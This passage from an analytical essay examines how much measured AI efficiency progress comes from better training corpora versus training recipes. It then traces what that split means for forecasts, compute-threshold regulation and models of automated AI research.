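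Even the measured value of clean text depends on training settings, because a badly trained model gains little from better text. The estimate of γ was about 0.39 or 0.40 at two sensible learning rates, but fell to 0.04 at a rate that was far too low and to 0.18 at one that was too high.

*How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?* (2026) treats low quality as noise that can vary during training. Its theorem splits the excess loss into a part that shrinks as the model learns and a part that accumulates noise, with recent noise counting most. The same text can therefore produce different losses depending on when the model sees the best of it, which a single Q per corpus does not capture. The noise part also divides the variance of the noise by the batch size, the amount of text used for each parameter update. Halving the variance reduces this part exactly as much as doubling the batch size,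 so even here a change in data can look like a change in method.

### One recipe on many real corpora

Li and colleagues compared real corpora in a testbed that fixes the model and the training recipe at each scale. Researchers may change only the text. At about 7 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens, the team compared four existing corpora with a newly filtered one. Scores are averages over 22 tasks, on a scale where guessing gets 0 and perfect answers get 100:

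| Corpus | Score |
|---|---|
| C4 | 34.2 |
| Dolma | 35.0 |
| RedPajama | 35.3 |
| RefinedWeb | 36.9 |
| New filtered corpus | 41.0 |

The team also trained a smaller model on C4 with the same learning rate, which allows a rough conversion of score differences into compute. The smaller model scored 22.1 with 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations and the larger one scored 34.2 with 5.7 × 10²¹, a gain of about 2.6 points per doubling of compute. At this rate, switching from C4 to RefinedWeb is worth about as much as doubling the compute, and switching to the new corpus is worth about as much as a sixfold increase.

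*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* draws slightly larger estimates from the same study. It puts most historical web corpora within a factor of 3 of each other and estimates a 10-fold gain for the new one. Li and colleagues report that their largest model performed about as well as Llama 3 8B across 53 tasks with 6.6 times less compute. But Meta also used a different training recipe, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the data. The controlled scores support a several-fold gain for the best corpus and only small differences among the older ones.

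Much of the new corpus's lead comes from the examples of good text that the team used to train the filter. The score was 41.0 when those examples were instructions with answers and popular explanations from Reddit, but 35.7 when they were Wikipedia articles. Text that resembles answers to questions seems to help most on tests made of questions. Leaked answers probably don't explain this, because removing passages that matched two of the benchmarks didn't lower the scores on them.

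Li and colleagues also checked whether the benefit of filtering depends on other choices. Corpora that did well with their usual transformer also did well with a modified transformer and with Mamba. Better training settings and better text seemed to them to give largely independent gains. That is roughly true of the 22-task average, where filtering added 2.7 points with the original settings and 4.4 with better ones. It is clearly false for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects:

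| | Original settings | Better settings |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 25.4 | 25.5 |
| With the filter | 29.2 | 38.3 |

Filtering added 3.8 points in one column and 12.8 in the other. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%, and the models trained on unfiltered text scored barely above that. Better settings may have improved those models in ways that MMLU couldn't measure. The choice of test therefore partly determines how much two gains appear to depend on each other.

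### Seven recipes on seven corpora

The September 2026 experiment varies both the training recipe and the data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose one published recipe and one public corpus to represent the state of the art. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and cover the architecture, optimiser, initial parameter values and learning-rate schedule. The corpora run from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to select text likely to improve a model.

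All the models used the same tokeniser and a context of 2,048 tokens. The experimenters trained them with five budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ operations. At each budget they tried several model sizes and kept the one with the lowest loss on unseen text from its own corpus, so that a poor balance between parameters and tokens wouldn't disadvantage any combination. They then scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

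They converted the differences in score into compute-equivalent gains. At the largest budget, these were:

| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Compute factor | Factor per year | Range per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 12.0 | 1.51 | 1.45 to 1.57 |
| Recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 | 1.19 to 1.29 |
| Both | About 15 | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 |

In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho had suggested that most software progress might come from better data. The results support this idea at this scale and on these tests. They are also the only estimates here that come from varying both historical corpora and historical recipes in one experiment.

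### Why the two factors don't multiply to the joint one

The rates in the first two rows of the table don't multiply to the joint rate in the third. Compounding 1.51 and 1.24 over six years gives a gain of about 43-fold, but the joint rate of 1.57 gives only 15-fold. The experimenters calculated the joint rate directly, by comparing the 2019 recipe on the 2019 corpus with the 2025 recipe on the 2025 corpus.

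Noise might explain some of the gap, but multiplying the low ends of the two separate ranges gives about 26-fold, which is above the joint range's high end of about 20-fold. If the ranges extend one standard deviation each way, as the experimenters' error bars do, and the errors are independent, the gap is about 2.4 standard errors. The errors probably aren't quite independent, because the comparisons may share some runs.

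The experimenters report that improvements in recipes and corpora hardly interact. They fitted the 49 scores at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations with one effect for each recipe and one for each corpus, and adding the two accounted for 88% of the variation. This is compatible with the gap between 43 and 15, because effects that add up in points don't have to multiply in compute.

Suppose at the largest budget a new corpus adds 8.0 points, a new recipe adds 4.2, and the two together add the sum, 12.2. If every combination gains 7.4 points from ten times the compute, the new corpus can match the old combination's score at the largest budget with 12 times less compute, the new recipe with 3.7 times less, and both together with 44 times less, so the factors multiply. Now suppose the combination of new recipe and new corpus gains 10.4 points from ten times the compute instead. It still leads by 12.2 points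 at the largest budget, but its score falls faster as the budget shrinks, so it drops to that same old score after a 15-fold cut rather than a 44-fold one.

The experiment may not have worked this way, but the example shows that 88% additivity and a joint factor of 15 can both be right. The 88% is also less informative than it sounds, because the experimenters trained each of the 49 combinations only once, and the remaining 12% could be either random variation or interaction between recipe and corpus. Adjusting for the 12 separate effects in the fit lowers the figure to about 84%. The figure is also an average over all 49 combinations, so it can be high even if the newest recipe and newest corpus combine unusually.

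If the separate factors overlap, the share that belongs to data depends on which change comes first:

| Order of changes | Factor for corpus | Factor for recipe | Corpus share of the gain (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus first | 12.0 | 1.25 | 92% |
| Recipe first | 4.1 | 3.7 | 52% |
| Average of both orders | 7.0 | 2.2 | 72% |

These figures assume that the experimenters measured the data and recipe factors separately, each from the 2019 starting point. They concluded that data contributed 3.24 times as much as recipes by dividing 12.0 by 3.7, which ignores the overlap between the two. Data accounts for at least half of the gain whichever factor is counted first, so that finding is more reliable than any exact share.

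### What small runs leave out

The joint rate of 1.57-fold a year is about half the 3-fold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated. The experimenters expected a lower figure because their models were too small to benefit from some inventions and their context lengths too short to benefit from others. They also used one tokeniser throughout, which excluded any gain from better ones. Their results depend on which recipe and corpus they picked for each year, and they don't claim to have picked the best available.

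They consider the recipe factors less certain than the error bars suggest, because small models are sensitive to settings that nobody can tune exhaustively. They tuned the learning rate at a few model sizes and extended the results with a formula. For OLMo 2, they used settings that its developers had published for small models, which may have given the newest recipe an advantage. But tuning the old recipes carefully may have made them better than they were in 2019, which would make progress in recipes look smaller.

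Some of the intermediate factors are also extrapolations. GPT-NeoX, one of the recipes, beat GPT-2 at budgets up to 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations but did worse at 10¹⁹, perhaps because of noise in the benchmark scores. To estimate how much compute GPT-NeoX would need to match GPT-2, the experimenters had to extend its curve beyond the largest run, and they did the same for the Pile. Neither extrapolation affects the 12.0 or the 3.7, which compare 2019 with 2025, but the reversal shows how much the result of a single comparison can depend on the budget.

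The choice of benchmark could matter more. A filter that selects useful explanations obviously helps with multiple-choice questions about everyday facts and school science. The experimenters expect that quite different work on data would improve scores on tests of programming or problem-solving.

Like Mohri, the experimenters think that filtering may help less in large training runs. But a small experiment can also overstate how useful old corpora would be in those runs. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ operations needs about 6 billion tokens, fewer than the roughly 9 billion in OpenWebText. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need nearly 6 trillion, or more than 600 passes through OpenWebText. Newer corpora would then have a large advantage because of their size, which the experiment couldn't measure. So it isn't clear whether the factor for data would rise or fall at larger scales.

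The experiment probably underestimates the value of recipes in one respect. The experimenters point out that much research on models has made large training runs possible, by keeping them stable and fitting them into memory. A technique that keeps a run of 10²⁵ operations from failing may save no compute in a run of 10¹⁹.

Most of the corpora are selections from the same public web archive, so the 12.0 figure mainly measures better selection. It doesn't include synthetic text or material that developers paid experts to write. The series starts with GPT-2, so all the recipes use transformers and the comparison leaves out the earlier switch from recurrent networks, which accounts for most of the gain that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* could reconstruct. The split between 12.0 and 3.7 therefore doesn't carry over to the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated.

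## What forecasts assume about datasets when they use a doubling time

Forecasters and policy researchers need estimates before anyone has worked out how much progress comes from data. Most of them take the 3-fold yearly reduction in compute that Ho and colleagues estimated and apply it to everyone who trains models. This is harmless for some purposes, but for others the result depends heavily on how much of the reduction came from better datasets.

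### Two readings of 3-fold a year

If better methods produced the whole reduction, a group that copies them gets the full 3-fold reduction a year. If half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from better training data, methods and data each contribute a factor of √3, or about 1.7, a year. A group that copies the methods but neither has the newer data nor can rebuild it then gets only the 1.7-fold reduction.

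| Years | Compute saved with methods and data | Compute saved with methods only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 2 | 9-fold | 3-fold |
| 3 | 27-fold | 5.2-fold |
| 5 | 243-fold | 16-fold |

The data share of one half is an assumption. If the share were 20%, methods alone would reduce the compute needed 14-fold after three years. If it were 72%, the average in the small experiment that paired seven recipes with seven corpora, they would reduce it only 2.5-fold.

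The table also exaggerates how much an outsider would miss, because a lot of good text is public. Anyone can download the seven corpora from that experiment, including the one that produced the 12-fold gain. The contrast applies mainly to private data, such as answers from paid experts.

Even the benefits of private data can spread. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, so once a developer releases a model, other people can adapt it with little compute and without seeing its training data. They can also use distillation to recover some of what the model learned. Methods don't always spread, since companies keep many of them secret.

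### Projecting effective compute

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies three trends to estimate the growth of effective compute: better hardware, larger investments in hardware and more efficient algorithms. It doesn't include data as a factor. The paper estimates that effective compute grows about 10-fold a year, which it describes as conservative. Since the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4-fold a year, this leaves about 2.5-fold for algorithms.

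A forecast of the leading developers' total progress doesn't need to separate the effects of better methods and better data, as long as the past mix of the two continues. These developers have both, so their compute savings reach 27-fold after three years however the credit is divided.

The forecast goes wrong if the mix of data and method improvements changes. If developers ran out of ways to improve their training text while methods kept improving as before, the leaders' own efficiency gains would slow to 1.7-fold a year. With physical compute growing 4-fold a year, effective compute would rise about 330-fold in three years instead of about 1,700-fold.

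The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to worry about this. It cites an estimate of roughly 10¹³ tokens of high-quality text on the public internet, and the largest training sets are already approaching that size. It also says that experts disagree about how long efficiency can keep rising, partly because good data is scarce.

A slowdown in compute would also change how much of the measured progress comes from algorithms and how much from data. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, so slower growth in compute would slow algorithmic progress. That assumption is plausible for new architectures, but it fits less well if much of the measured progress came from paying chemists and programmers to write training examples, which takes money and people but little compute.

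Forecasters can also count data twice. Bengio and colleagues list compute (growing about 5-fold a year), algorithms (2-fold to 6-fold) and data (2.5-fold) as separate drivers of progress. They don't multiply the three figures, and forecasters shouldn't either, because the compute and algorithm figures already include data. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, so growth in dataset size is part of the growth in compute. The gains from better text are part of the efficiency estimate.

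Some projections use a doubling time that mostly excludes gains from better data. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) illustrates how fast losses might fall by using the 16-month doubling time that Hernandez and Brown measured on ImageNet, where the training photographs stayed the same. At that rate, efficiency rises 4.8-fold in three years. This is close to the 5.2-fold gain from methods alone in the table above, but it doesn't confirm the assumption of one half, because labelling photographs and predicting text are different tasks. Anyone who applies the ImageNet rate to language models implicitly assumes that training text stops improving.

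Forecasts also assume that gains on the measured tasks carry over to the abilities being forecast. This is least certain for data that developers chose with a benchmark in mind. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho says that models generalise well enough for this to make him only slightly more sceptical of fast progress. He also mentions that Ajeya Cotra lowered the rate of software progress in her forecast of transformative AI for a similar reason. Her original median was around 2050, and Ho cites Scott Alexander's argument that it may have been more than a decade too late because her rate was too low.

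### How soon a capability falls below a threshold

Some governments apply extra rules to AI models trained with more than a set number of operations. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), 10²⁶ operations has become a standard threshold for additional scrutiny. The threshold is a proxy for capability and risk, so it becomes less useful as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute.

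Policy papers generally treat this as a problem of algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the 3-fold rate to argue that inspectors must monitor a growing amount of compute, or a large amount from the start. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that new architectures and training techniques would soon make any fixed threshold outdated. It recommends letting regulators revise thresholds quickly, as the EU AI Act does by allowing the European Commission to update them without full parliamentary approval.

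In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett writes that with algorithmic progress of 3-fold to 60-fold a year, governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, and eventually people could train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. His discussion of algorithmic progress doesn't mention training data.

Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, and that inspectors would miss a training run of 10²⁴. The compute needed then has to fall 100-fold before someone could train such a model in secret. The table shows how long that would take:

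| Yearly reduction | With methods and data | With methods only (half the log gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

Without the data, the time is twice as long in every row. But moving from the bottom of Barnett's range to the top shortens the time by a factor of 3.7, so the uncertainty about the overall rate matters more here than the assumed split.

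Counting on the longer times would be risky for a regulator. A large company that trains near the threshold already has good data, so the full rate applies to it. A secret project might lack good data, but it could use public corpora, steal a private corpus or distil a released model. The longer times are realistic only for skills that depend on hard-to-obtain data, and only while that data stays private.

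The split between data and algorithms matters more for rules about research. Barnett considers a regime that would also restrict research that makes AI more capable in general. If half the progress comes from data, a rule that covered only new algorithms would leave the compute requirement falling 1.7-fold a year. A broader rule could also cover work on datasets, but it might be harder to enforce. Barnett sees an advantage in the small number of researchers who can advance the frontier, but probably many more people collect, write and check training data.

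*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that limits on compute may slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. Such limits would also slow work on data filters, because developers test a filter by training models on the text it selects, but they would have less effect on the collection of new expert answers.

Bengio and colleagues likewise advise regulators to prepare for rapid changes in efficiency. They write that, at the upper bound of current estimates, developers could match a given capability with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. These numbers look too low for an upper bound. Over four years, they correspond to gains of only 1.8-fold to 3.2-fold a year, but the top of the report's own range is 6-fold a year, which would compound to about 1,300-fold.

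### Automated research with fixed training compute

If AI systems take over AI research, they might improve AI software, which would make them better researchers, and so on. Economists have begun to ask whether this loop could keep accelerating without more chips or more human researchers. To model it, they need an estimate of how much progress a given amount of research produces, which they calculate from the historical rate of progress.

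Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1:

1. The return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple each year, so the return is 1.
2. The proportional increase in research effort when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
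3. The response of capability to efficiency, which they put at about 6.5.

The condition therefore holds if one index point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Their rough estimate for recent models is 9%, and even that is probably too high because it relies on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them.

They take the tripling of efficiency from Ho and colleagues, so it includes better data. If half the gain came from data, and more research effort would not have improved the data any faster, the return to research falls to 0.5. The table shows what this does to the condition, and what happens with Ho's own best guess of 10-fold a year:

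| Yearly progress due to research | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 1.7-fold (half of 3-fold) | 0.5 | 31% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3.2-fold (half of 10-fold) | 1.05 | 15% |

The 9% estimate is enough in the 10-fold row but falls short in three of the rows. But the 10-fold row may be too favourable, because it combines a recent rate of progress with an older growth rate for research effort. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months, which suggests that research effort has lately grown much faster than 3-fold a year.

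Cunningham and colleagues consider data as a possible bottleneck, citing Millidge among others. But they also cite the finding by Ho and colleagues that most progress acts like an increase in data, and take it to imply that data will not become a bottleneck. That conclusion follows only if models learned to get more out of each token, which the regression can't show. If the text improved instead, past progress relied on a supply of ever better text, which makes a bottleneck more likely.

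Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a different model but a similar ratio. Efficiency grows at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year and research staff at 0.86, which gives a return of 1.07, barely above the 1 that an explosion requires. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations, and uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the variation in whether one occurs, more than all his other inputs combined.

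The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates that treat data differently:

| Estimate | Rate per year | Weight | Includes better data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling prices for running models | 1.17 | 1/2 | Yes |
| Language-model regression | 0.99 | 1/6 | Yes |
| ImageNet regression | 0.92 | 1/6 | Mostly not |
| Scale-independent inventions, tested on one corpus | 0.09 | 1/6 | Mostly not |

If half of each of the first two rates came from data that researchers can't improve any faster, the average would drop to 0.54 and the return to 0.63, well below 1. Tadepalli doesn't split the rates this way. He evidently counts work on data as research, since he includes the removal of duplicated web text among the easy research gains that developers have already used up.

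That may well be right, in which case the lower returns don't apply. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has noted that many past improvements in pre-training corpora look like things automated researchers could find by experiment. They could train models on different versions of a corpus and keep the version that gives the best results.

Ho suggests that data might offer a way around a limit on training compute. If most past gains came from a few inventions that save more compute in larger runs, automated researchers would struggle to repeat them with a fixed amount of training compute. Better data may not have this problem, so he speculates that AI systems might accelerate progress just by building better environments for reinforcement learning. He doesn't know how far this could go, and the benefits of data could also depend on scale. He thinks a software explosion is less likely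 than he did before he looked into the question, but he doesn't rule it out.

Cunningham and colleagues say filtering pre-training text appears to give a one-time boost, since a developer can remove the same junk only once. They think post-training data may be easier to expand and automate. AI systems can write practice problems in mathematics or programming and check the answers themselves, but in fields where checking takes a human expert or a laboratory, the available people and equipment would still limit how fast the supply of good data grows.

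Greenblatt's experiments would also need compute. Small ones could lead researchers to choose the wrong corpus for the final model, since strict filters tend to work better only in small training runs.
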